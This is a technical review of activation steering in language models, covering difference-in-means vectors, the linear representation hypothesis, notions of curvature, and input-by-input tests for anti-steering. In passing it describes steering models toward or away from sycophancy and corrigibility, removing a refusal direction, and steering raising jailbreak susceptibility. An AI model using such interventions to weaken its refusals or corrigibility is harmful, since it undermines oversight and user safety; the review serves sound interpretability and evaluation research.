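# Representation geometry and activation steering in language models: how local structure changes what an intervention does

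## What a steering vector does, and what "curvature" can mean

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to the intermediate results of its computation, without changing its trained weights. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) presented Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, with the opinion that we should eat only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when they added a "sycophancy" vector and advised against it when they subtracted the same vector. Building such a vector took them less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

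The usual steering method adds the same vector to a model's activations whatever the input. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the model's internal space is laid out, which much recent work describes in terms of "curvature". Researchers use that word for several largely unrelated quantities.

### From a token to a probability

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds an update computed from the vectors of that token and the earlier ones. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B.

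After the last layer the model takes the final activation λ and compares it with a stored vector wᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary. The result, zᵢ = wᵢ·λ, is that token's logit, a score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Steering intervenes somewhere along the stack. At a chosen layer the operator replaces the activation h by

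h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. The later layers then carry on from the shifted activation.

Most work gets v by subtraction. One collects activations h⁺ on N examples that show a behaviour and h⁻ on M examples that lack it, and takes the difference of the two averages:

v = (1/N) Σ h⁺ − (1/M) Σ h⁻

This is the difference-in-means vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs, which reduces the noise, and called their method contrastive activation addition (CAA). Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but only one ends with the answer letter that shows the behaviour. Since the prompts differ only in that letter, most of what the question contributes cancels out. Panickssery and colleagues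 added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. On questions about corrigibility (whether the model accepts being changed), the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength −1. Larger strengths made the model's free-form text worse.

How far a given strength moves an activation depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) writes the difference of means as a length times a unit vector, so a strength of 1 moves an activation by the full distance between the means. If someone first rescales v to length one, a strength of 1 moves the activation by one unit instead.

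### The same push, a different effect

The corrigibility figures are averages over 50 questions. The effect on any single question depends on where the model started before steering.

Suppose the model can answer only Yes or No, and we steer at the last layer. The probability of Yes is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g = (w_Yes − w_No)·h is the gap between the two logits. Adding αv to the activation h changes the gap by α(w_Yes − w_No)·v. This change doesn't depend on h, so it is the same for every input. Suppose it raises the gap by 2.

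| Gap before | Gap after | Probability of Yes before | Probability of Yes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| −6 | −4 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

Everything up to the softmax is perfectly linear here, and still the probability rises about thirty times as far on one input as on the other. Ratios reverse the ranking: the smaller probability grew sevenfold, the larger less than threefold. On the scale of the gap itself, which for two options equals the logarithm of the odds, the two inputs responded equally. A report that a vector works on some inputs and not on others therefore needs to name its scale. (Most real models also rescale the final activation before computing logits, so even at the last layer the shift is only roughly constant. Further down the stack nothing guarantees it.)

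Some evidence suggests that the log-odds picture describes real steering fairly well, within limits. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say statements typical of, for example, a psychopath or a narcissist. As they raised the steering strength, the probability of the answer matching the persona followed an S-shaped curve, as expected if each unit of strength shifts the log-odds by a constant amount. The pattern held for strengths between −3 and 3 on three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 on two others, but broke down outside those ranges. Their model also included the number of examples in the prompt, and its predictions for held-out strengths correlated at 0.98 with the observed probabilities. But they fitted averages over many inputs and report that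 the model fits averages better than raw data, so it remains unclear whether each input receives the same shift.

### The vocabulary of geometry

A manifold is a set of points that looks like ordinary flat space up close but may bend as a whole, like a circle or the surface of a ball. It can be written as M = {s(u)}, where u is a short list of coordinates and s maps each u to a point in the larger space. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the days of the week lie in order around a loop. One coordinate, the position in the week, therefore describes a curve in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), who study the same tasks in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, explicitly do not claim that a true smooth manifold exists in any model,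 only that a smooth approximation is useful. Their data for each task are a few hundred facts, each written in about 21 paraphrases.

A metric is a rule that gives a length to a small step δ taken at the point h:

length² = δᵀ G(h) δ

With G equal to the identity matrix I, this is Pythagoras' theorem. Other choices make some directions longer than others, or make the same step longer in one place than in another. Adding up the small lengths along a path π gives the length of the path, and a geodesic is the shortest path between two points:

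length(π) = ∫₀¹ √( π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t) ) dt

When the metric G is the identity, geodesics are straight lines, which is why Oozeer and colleagues treat linear steering as one choice of geometry among others.

The Jacobian J = ∂f/∂h is the matrix of first derivatives of a later quantity f(h), so a small change δ in the activation h changes f by about Jδ. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of a quantity L, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂vᵢ∂vⱼ, and describes how the slope of L changes as v changes.

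The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the Yes/No example, the same push gives a divergence of 0.46 on the input with gap −1 and 0.011 on the input with gap −6.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that for a small step δ the divergence is about ½ δᵀJᵀFJδ, where J maps the step to the last layer and F, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the softmax is there. The matrix JᵀFJ is then a metric on activations that measures a step by how far it moves the prediction. With two tokens and the gap as the coordinate, F is p(1 − p), which is 0.20 at a gap of −1 and 0.0025 at −6. The approximation is only good for small steps. For a push of 2, it gives 0.39 at a gap of −1, where the true divergence is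 0.46, and 0.005 at −6, where it is 0.011.

### What "curvature" refers to

A model's ordinary activations lie near a surface, and manifold curvature is the bending of that surface. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows it in a small model trained to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car form a bent string. Moving an activation along the string made the car travel smoothly up and down the hill, while some straight lines between two positions crossed regions where the picture became garbled. A short straight step of length s, taken along the tangent of a circle of radius R, ends about s²/2R away from the circle, so doubling the steering strength, which doubles s, roughly quadruples that distance. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the bending in artificial data and found that straight steps strayed further from the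 surface as the strength grew, and that linear steering fell further behind a curved alternative as the bending grew. Artificial data can confirm the geometry but cannot show how bent a language model's activations are.

Loss curvature concerns how the output responds to steering. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) takes the loss −log p(y), where y is a token that signals the wanted behaviour at the first generated position, and computes its Hessian with respect to the steering vector, called the steering Hessian. One part of this Hessian comes from the softmax and the Jacobian, and would remain if every later layer were linear. The other part comes from the nonlinearity of those layers. According to the paper, the softmax part usually dominates. In the Yes/No example every logit is linear, so only the softmax part is present, and the second derivative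 of −log p with respect to the gap is still p(1 − p), or 0.20 at a gap of −1. A large steering Hessian is therefore not evidence that a concept lies on a curve.

In a third usage, curvature means how sharply a path turns. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, follow the activations of successive tokens xₖ, xₖ₊₁, xₖ₊₂ at one layer and measure the angle between one step and the next. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, sharper recent turns went with more uncertainty about the next token. The correlation was weak, peaking at about 0.15, or about 2 per cent of the variance. However, pushing the activations in directions aligned with the recent path did shift the uncertainty, while misaligned pushes did not. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*,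 measure turning across words in Qwen3-4B. They also follow a single word up through the layers and divide the length of its path by the direct distance between its ends, which gives 1 for a straight line.

Even within this usage, the numbers are not directly comparable. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports both the angle and the Menger curvature, which is one over the radius of the circle through three successive points. Doubling the size of every activation would halve the Menger curvature but leave the angle unchanged. Neither measure determines the shape of the underlying surface, because a path can zigzag across a flat sheet.

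A space can be flat even if steps in different directions have different lengths. Wang and colleagues combine the two properties when they describe the usual steering update as treating activation space as flat, "as if a step cost the same in every direction". Suppose a one-unit step north is three times as long as a one-unit step east, everywhere in the space. Multiplying the north coordinate by three removes the difference. In general, any constant metric G that gives every nonzero step a positive length can be written as AᵀA, and it becomes the identity in the new coordinates Ah. Such a space is flat in the mathematical sense, and its shortest paths are still straight lines. Only a metric that varies from point to point can be curved, but not every varying metric is. In the Yes/No example, p(1 − p) varies eightyfold between the two inputs, yet along a single coordinate we can always remove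 the variation by changing the scale from point to point.

Penalizing movement more in some directions than in others can change the best direction to steer in, but a curved path can be better than a straight one only if the penalties change along the way. The loop of weekdays bends through activation space, so a straight step cannot follow it, but it has no intrinsic curvature because it is one-dimensional.

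### The decisions, in order

Someone planning an intervention has to make roughly the following choices. If a plain fixed vector works on nearly every input, most of the later choices are unnecessary.

1. What to measure, on which scale, and which other changes in the output count as damage. Log-odds show whether the push is uniform, while probabilities and sampled text are closer to what a user sees.
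2. What to assume about the concept. Using one vector for all inputs leans on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions.
3. Whether a difference-in-means vector already does the job, judged input by input, since an average can hide reversals.
4. Whether the activations for the concept lie near a line or near a curve.
5. Which path to take: a straight push, or a route that follows the curve.
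6. Which direction to push in. The candidates include the raw difference of means, a direction corrected for its effect on the rest of the output, and a vector stripped of its most sensitive components.
7. At which layer and token positions to intervene, and how strongly.
8. Whether the geometry measured on one set of prompts still holds on the prompts the model will meet in use.

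## What it means to say that a concept is a direction

Someone who adds the same steering vector to every input assumes that the same change to the model's activations will always turn "male" into "female", or English into French. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 16 papers that used the phrase up to the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis as a reason for using linear tools without testing it. The phrase covers several claims, and not all of them imply that one vector works for every input.

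### From word offsets to superposition

In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported that in the word vectors of a recurrent network, an older type of language model, the step from "man" to "woman" was nearly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Adding the vector for "woman" to the one for "king" and subtracting the one for "man" therefore gave a vector close to "queen". This worked better for some words than for others. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75 per cent of such analogies on earlier tests but less than 30 per cent on the larger Big Analogy Test Set.

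The current form of the hypothesis goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. An activation is then a sum:

h = b + x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …

Here b is a baseline, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a plane holds three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Each pair has a cosine of −0.5, so adding one unit of any feature lowers the reading for each of the other two by half a unit. The overlap is much smaller in 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016 (1/√4,096). A model can therefore store far more than 4,096 features with little interference, provided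 that few are active at once.

Templeton and colleagues later found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it steered the model's text towards the bridge. But because of superposition, a steering vector can match its feature perfectly and still disturb other features.

### A formal version for the last layer

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) gave the linear representation hypothesis testable definitions in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They work at the last layer, where they call the final activation λ the context embedding and each token's stored vector wᵢ its unembedding.

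A concept, in their sense, is something one can change in the output while leaving the rest alone. They specify it with counterfactual pairs, tokens that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and Russian, because a word can't be switched from English to both French and Russian at once.

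A concept has a direction r if the difference between the two tokens points the same way in every pair:

w_queen − w_king = a r,  w_woman − w_man = a′ r,  with a and a′ positive

We can also use this direction to read the concept. By the softmax formula, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are (w_queen − w_king)·λ = a(r·λ), so r works as a probe for gender without any training. It has an advantage over a trained probe because it comes from word pairs that differ only in gender. If the French texts in a training set were mostly about men, a trained probe could pick up that correlation.

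Changing the concept requires a vector v with two properties. First, r·v must be positive, because adding αv to λ changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by αa r·v. Second, r′·v must be zero for the reading direction r′ of every separable concept, a condition that *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls causal selectivity. Park and colleagues compute v from r rather than by comparing contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", because contexts that differ in exactly one respect are hard to find.

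For this they need an inner product, a generalized dot product that fixes lengths and angles, and training does not supply one. Multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by (A⁻¹)ᵀ, and all logits stay the same while the angles between token vectors change. Park and colleagues choose an inner product under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular, and call it the causal inner product. To estimate it, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French tells us next to nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. A suitable inner product is then

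⟨r, r′⟩ = rᵀC⁻¹r′

where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors across the vocabulary. (The theory leaves one number per dimension open. They set all of these to one, and say that they have no principle for the choice.) The steering vector is v = C⁻¹r.

A two-dimensional example shows what the correction does. Let the reading direction be (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language. Adding the gender direction to an activation raises both readings by 1. Suppose that the two concepts vary independently and equally across the vocabulary. Then C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and the steering vector for gender is (1, −1). Adding this vector raises the gender reading by 1 and leaves the language reading unchanged. Because the metric C⁻¹ is the same everywhere, the best path is still a straight line.

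Adding any vector produces a uniform shift in log-odds, as the earlier Yes/No example showed. Under the hypothesis, a single vector also works for all the pairs that express a concept and leaves separable concepts unchanged. The factor a can still differ between pairs, so the same strength may move "king" towards "queen" further than "roi" towards "reine".

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on Llama 2 7B, including verb forms, plurals, countries and capitals, gender, and four pairs of languages. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the words in all pairs but one, then measured how well the omitted pair's difference lined up with that average. The omitted pairs lined up much better than random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The French–Spanish direction, computed from single words, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia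 passages, while the gender direction did not.

To test steering, they added v to the final activation on prompts such as "Long live the". The gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" roughly unchanged. On "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king" without steering, "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and "queen" from 0.2. At 0.4, "king" was no longer among the top five. But the vector is only approximately selective for gender. In their list of top words, "Queen" ranks above "queen" at strengths 0 and 0.1 and below it from 0.2, although a vector that changed only gender should not affect the odds of a capital letter.

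They also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions in a space of this size are nearly perpendicular anyway. Lee and colleagues cite work by Golechha and colleagues showing that whitening, the change of coordinates that turns the causal inner product into an ordinary dot product, can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the same inner product across languages and treats values near zero as a sign of approximate separability, so the same problem applies. The exceptions in Park and colleagues' data are more informative, because they form a pattern that random directions would not produce. Concepts about verb forms overlapped with one another, and capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish.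 French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, whereas German capitalizes all nouns.

All of this holds for the last layer and for a narrow kind of concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method only covers two-valued concepts that single-token pairs can express, so it does not apply to sycophancy. Lee and colleagues add that the formal results do not cover intermediate layers, where probes and steering usually work best. They consider the reason for this mismatch an open problem.

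### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts have no natural opposite. An output can be about an animal, but "dog" has no non-animal counterpart. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) represent such a feature by a vector with a definite length, whereas the earlier theory used only a direction. A category whose members are mammal, bird, fish and reptile is then the shape whose corners are the four members' vectors. If the model can produce every possible split of probability among the members, the shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four.

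Each edge of that shape is a steering vector. Adding the edge from mammal to bird should make the output about birds instead of mammals. The edge from fish to reptile points in a different direction, so no single fixed vector represents the change to "a different kind of animal".

The theory also predicts that the difference between a specific concept's vector and a more general one's is perpendicular to the general concept's vector. For example, the vector for mammal minus the vector for animal should be perpendicular to the vector for animal, so moving from animal to mammal adds detail without making the output more or less about animals. Its proponents estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in Gemma and Llama 3, and report that the results support the theory.

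The LessWrong post *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* counters that right angles and polytopes turn up practically everywhere, including where they should not. Lee and colleagues object to a comparison that replaces the parent concept's vector with a random vector u. In a high-dimensional space, the vector m for mammal is nearly perpendicular to u, so (m − u)·u is about −u·u. If m and u have equal length, the cosine between m − u and u is about −0.71, whereas a right angle would give 0. The random parent was therefore bound to fail the right-angle test, and it proves little that the real parent does better. Someone who wants to steer with such vectors would learn more by adding them to the model's activations and watching the output.

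### Why training might produce directions

The definitions say what a direction would be, but not why a model should have any. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive directions from next-token prediction. In their simplified picture of text, a context settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next token settles them all. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty and leaves gender open. Suppose the model has learned the same log-odds k of female over male in every context that leaves gender open. Then for every such context λ,

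(w_queen − w_king)·λ = k  and  (w_woman − w_man)·λ = k

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the two difference vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to all of these contexts, so their components within the space the contexts span are equal. The assumption is strong, though, because it holds if the concepts are independent in the training data, and in real text they often aren't.

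Jiang and colleagues therefore give another argument, based on contexts that do determine the gender. In these contexts the wrong word should have a probability of zero, which a softmax can only approach by widening the gap between the logits. So gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, keeps lengthening the difference between the two token vectors. The direction of that difference converges to the one that separates "male" contexts from "female" contexts by the widest margin. Because the contexts are the same for every word pair, every pair ends up with the same direction.

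The proof covers a simplified part of training in which the context vectors stay fixed. If the context vectors are also trained, and all vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the directions for contexts and tokens line up as well. This may be why ordinary dot products often give sensible results even though the training objective does not single them out. In simulations with three to seven concepts, average cosines ranged from 0.97 to just under 1. In Llama 2 7B, the difference between French and Spanish contexts lined up better with matching word concepts than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

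Trained networks rarely reach perfect alignment. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) try to explain how close they come. They train networks on shapes that are square or circular and red or blue, then measure the cosine between the step from circle to square among red shapes and the same step among blue ones. If the cosine is 0.6, steering along the red step moves a blue shape only 60 per cent as far along its own step, and the rest of the push is perpendicular to that step. If the cosine is negative, the push moves the blue shape backwards along its step.

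For a small network without nonlinearities they solve the whole course of training exactly. The cosine ends at

(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ describes the inputs and ν_y the targets the network learns to produce. Each ν is the strength of the variation that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the variation that depends on shape alone. With νₓ = 1 and ν_y = 0.04 the final cosine is 0.67. It reaches 1 only if one of the two is zero. Clean class labels make ν_y zero, but next-token prediction need not, because each target is one word sampled from many possible ones.

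The cosine's final value does not depend on the initial weights, but its path there does. When the weights start very small, the cosine climbs close to 1 and can stay there for a long time before falling to its final value. A real training run may stop during that stretch, so two models trained on the same data could differ in how well one vector transfers between contexts.

Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, applying a nonlinear function from either of two families never strengthens the alignment and generally weakens it. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, by removing the nonlinearity from the block just before the final activations. Alignment rose for all 18 language-pair concepts, each with 80 word pairs. Probes carried over to new cases at least as well as before for 17 of the 18 concepts, and their accuracy rose by about one percentage point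 on average, which is a small gain. The exact formula comes from a network with two concepts and no nonlinearity, so the work is more useful as evidence that alignment can fall short than for calculating the shortfall in a language model.

The training data also affect which relations are linear. Lee and colleagues describe a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B by Merullo and colleagues. Relations whose two parts often appear together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, tended to be linear, while those whose parts appear together less often, such as a company and its chief executive, did not.

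### Why a probe and a steering vector are different objects

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is really a family of claims. They separate its members by asking which changes of coordinates leave each claim intact. (The "group action" of the title is a set of allowed changes together with a rule for how each object transforms.)

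Suppose we describe every activation in new coordinates, h′ = Ah. A steering vector v is a difference between activations, so it becomes Av. A probe r must still give each activation the same score, r′·h′ = r·h, so it becomes r′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀr.

The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. If we stretch the second coordinate of the activation space tenfold, (1, 0) stays the same whether we add it to activations or use it as a linear probe to read them. But (1, 1) becomes (1, 10) if we add it to activations, and (1, 0.1) if we use it as a probe and want its readings to stay the same.

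| (1, 1) used as | After the stretch | Cosine with (1, 0) before | Cosine with (1, 0) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a steering vector | (1, 10) | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| a probe | (1, 0.1) | 0.71 | 0.995 |

The new probe gives the same scores as the old one. An activation at (3, 2), which had a score of 5, is now at (3, 20), and its score is still 3 + 2 = 5. A steering vector's effect on the score is also unchanged, since adding (1, 0) raises the score by 1 in both descriptions. But the cosine between the probe and the steering vector changes, and so does the effect of using the probe's own weights as the steering vector. Adding (1, 1) in the old coordinates raises the score by 2, while adding (1, 0.1) in the new ones raises it by only 1.01.

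At the last layer, such a change of coordinates, with a matching change to the token vectors, leaves every output probability the same. Inside an attention head, the part of a layer that compares tokens with one another, the vectors being compared can be changed in a similar way without affecting the output. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles measured inside the head depend on the choice of coordinates and are not properties of the function the model computes. This change doesn't alter the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there, where most steering happens.

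Other claims remain true under any linear change of coordinates. For example, parallel steps stay parallel, and a plane remains a plane. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a theorem that, under some conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them.

One can object that the angles in a trained model are facts about that particular model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they want evidence from several training runs before anyone generalizes. The objection seems to me nearly decisive for someone who steers a single model at a single layer, because the coordinates are given and subtracting two averages requires no angles. The distinction matters in practice when someone uses probe weights as a steering vector, compares a probe with a steering vector by cosine, or applies a vector from one layer at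 another.

Claims about directions can also overlook a vector's length. Arditi and colleagues computed one difference-in-means vector for refusal. They added it to activations, where its length affects the result, and they also removed each activation's component along it, which depends only on the line the vector spans. Both interventions worked, and the paper presents them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues reply that a vector with a length is a different object from a line, so neither experiment supports a conclusion as strong as the joint one.

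### Which claim a fixed vector needs

Yao and colleagues distinguish the displacement, decodability, superposition and subspace versions of the hypothesis. They differ in what they imply for steering.

| Version | What it claims | One vector for every input? | Room for circles and planes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Changing the concept always adds nearly the same vector v | Yes | Not for steps around a circle |
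| Decodability | Some probe reads the concept from the activation | No | Yes |
| Superposition | An activation is a sum of feature directions | It adds the same amount of the feature, but may disturb others | Yes, if one feature may use several directions |
| Subspace | The concept lies in a line, a plane or a larger flat space | Not in general | Yes |

A fixed steering vector relies on the concept being a direction in the sense of a displacement. Suppose the activations for two matching inputs differ by exactly v at every position the later layers use. Adding v to the first input's activations at those positions then gives the second's, so the later layers compute what they would have computed for the second input, however nonlinear they are. When the match is only approximate, the result depends on how those layers transform the error.

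The days of the week are a counterexample to the displacement version but not to the others. If the seven days lie evenly around a circle, each step to the next day is turned about 51 degrees from the previous step. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday have a cosine of −0.90, so a "next day" vector learned on Monday points almost opposite to the step needed on Thursday. The circle lies in a plane, so a linear probe can still read a day's position in that plane.

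A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that steering with a fixed vector will work. It may not even show that the model uses the feature the probe detects. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a representation contains a feature in linear form from the claim that later layers rely on it, and only an intervention can test the second claim. A probe's accuracy can also depend on how the feature is defined. In a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear probes reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when they classified pieces as black or white, and 99 per cent when they classified them as "my piece" or "your piece".

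Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who invokes the hypothesis should name the model, the layer, the feature and the set of inputs, and say whether the claim is about what the activations contain or what the model does with them. These details make the claim falsifiable, unlike the older statement that some features are directions, which can be defended against any counterexample by saying that it was not one of those features.

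Computing a steering vector does not test the displacement version, because a difference can be computed between any two means. Suppose the concept moves half of the inputs by (3, 0) and the other half by (−1, 0). The difference in means is (1, 0), which is opposite to how the second half moves.

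## Measuring where a fixed steering vector fails

A difference-in-means vector can push half of the inputs the wrong way, and inspecting the vector won't show this. Detecting the failure requires steering held-out inputs and checking each result separately. The test takes little more than two model runs per input, so it should come before any geometric remedy.

### How to test a vector input by input

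Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) say in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that they were the first to report how the effect of steering varies between individual inputs. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, most of which a language model had written to test for traits such as narcissism or a wish for power. They usually built each vector from 40 per cent of a set, used 10 per cent to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half.

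On each test question x they took the gap g between the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and the logit of the other answer. The effect of steering is the change in that gap:

Δg(x) = g_steered(x) − g_unsteered(x)

The unsteered run matters because a model that answers sycophantically under steering might have given the same answer without it. The gap is also a fairer scale than the probability, as the Yes/No example showed.

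An input is anti-steered if Δg is negative. If steering raises the gap by 0.8 on every input, the mean effect is 0.8 and the anti-steered share is zero. If steering instead raises the gap by 2 on 60 per cent of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the mean is still 0.8, but the anti-steered share is 40 per cent.

A vector unrelated to the behaviour would raise the gap about as often as it lowers it. A share near 50 per cent therefore means that the vector has no consistent effect, and only a share well above that would indicate a general reversal. The share also counts a drop of 0.01 the same as a drop of 5, so a plot of all the Δg values is useful too. A share of one third has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 500 test inputs and about 7 with 50.

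Definitions of anti-steering differ slightly. Tan and colleagues measure the gap at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line for each input and call its slope the steerability. Later work often compares only strengths 0 and 1. If the gap on an input rises by 1 whether one adds or subtracts the vector, the slope is zero, but comparing strengths 0 and 1 counts the input as a success.

Adding a large vector may also change the output whatever its direction, so the test should include other vectors of the same length. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes such controls for vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In a Llama model, the intended vector had a normalized effect of 0.82, while four comparison vectors had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector reached 0.54, a random one 0.18, and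 three non-random comparison vectors between 0.61 and 0.67. The effect in Qwen was therefore not specific to the intended direction, and testing only the intended vector would have missed this.

Two-option questions reveal little about off-target change, because the gap between two logits can look normal even when the model's free text becomes incoherent. One can measure the KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions on prompts unrelated to the behaviour, and have a person or another model rate free-form answers for relevance and coherence. Safety should be checked separately. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites a framework for this called SteeringSafety, and a paper on how benign steering can unintentionally make a model easier to jailbreak (talk into breaking its rules).

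The last comparison is between steering and a prompt that asks for the behaviour. If the prompt works as well on the same inputs with less damage, there is little reason to steer unless the operator has a reason to avoid prompting.

### Anti-steering in 40 datasets

Tan and colleagues found that in several of their datasets, the vector shifted the model's behavior the wrong way on almost half of the inputs. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, two small open models that are now old. The effect varied widely between inputs in every dataset. On questions about accepting a neutral change of goals, most effects clustered around a positive value. In other datasets, such as one on short-sightedness about rewards, the effects formed two clusters, one of which was sometimes below zero.

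Part of the explanation is the letter assigned to each answer. The answer showing the behaviour was sometimes option A and sometimes option B, and steering often moved the model further for one letter than for the other. Suppose that steering raises the gap by 0.5 through the behaviour itself, and adds 1 if that answer is A or subtracts 1 if it is B. If the two letters are equally common, the gap rises by 1.5 on half of the inputs and falls by 0.5 on the other half. The mean effect is then 0.5, even though half of the inputs are anti-steered.

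Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training examples, which should have cancelled a simple preference for one letter out of the vector, but the bias remained. It favoured B in the questions about goals and A in a set about the model's self-awareness. Where the answers were Yes or No, steering generally worked better towards Yes. Correcting for a model's ordinary preference for one letter doesn't help, because that preference affects the gap before steering, while this bias affects how far steering moves the gap. The letter and the choice of Yes or No explained a large part of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

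When the search for the best layer was repeated on the datasets with the worst results, the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them, so the failures did not come from steering at the wrong depth. The ranking of datasets by steerability correlated at 0.77 between the two models, and correlations were also high with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. How hard a behaviour is to steer therefore seems to depend largely on the behaviour itself or on the questions about it.

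### Can the training activations predict failure?

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined the activations used to compute the vector for signs that steering would fail. They used 36 of these multiple-choice datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 training examples and 500 test inputs for each vector. They varied the training prompts in seven ways, for example by adding an instruction or five worked examples. Every type of prompt gave a positive effect on average, but 29 to 43 per cent of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. Across datasets, the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent.

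Braun and colleagues' first predictor is the agreement between the training examples, measured by the cosine between the steering vector and the difference in activations for each pair of examples. A modest cosine means the examples agree very little with one another. If all the differences have the same length and a typical cosine of 0.2 with their average, then two of them typically have a cosine of only 0.04 with each other. Datasets with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer anti-steered inputs.

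The second predictor is how well the two classes of activations separate along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues project every activation onto the line through the two class means and compute the discriminability index

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √( ½(σ₊² + σ₋²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each class on that line. If the means lie 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4, and for bell-shaped distributions only about 2 per cent of each class falls on the wrong side of the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and about 31 per cent does. Higher values of d′ also went with larger effects and fewer reversals. The two predictors correlate with each other, so they may not be independent evidence.

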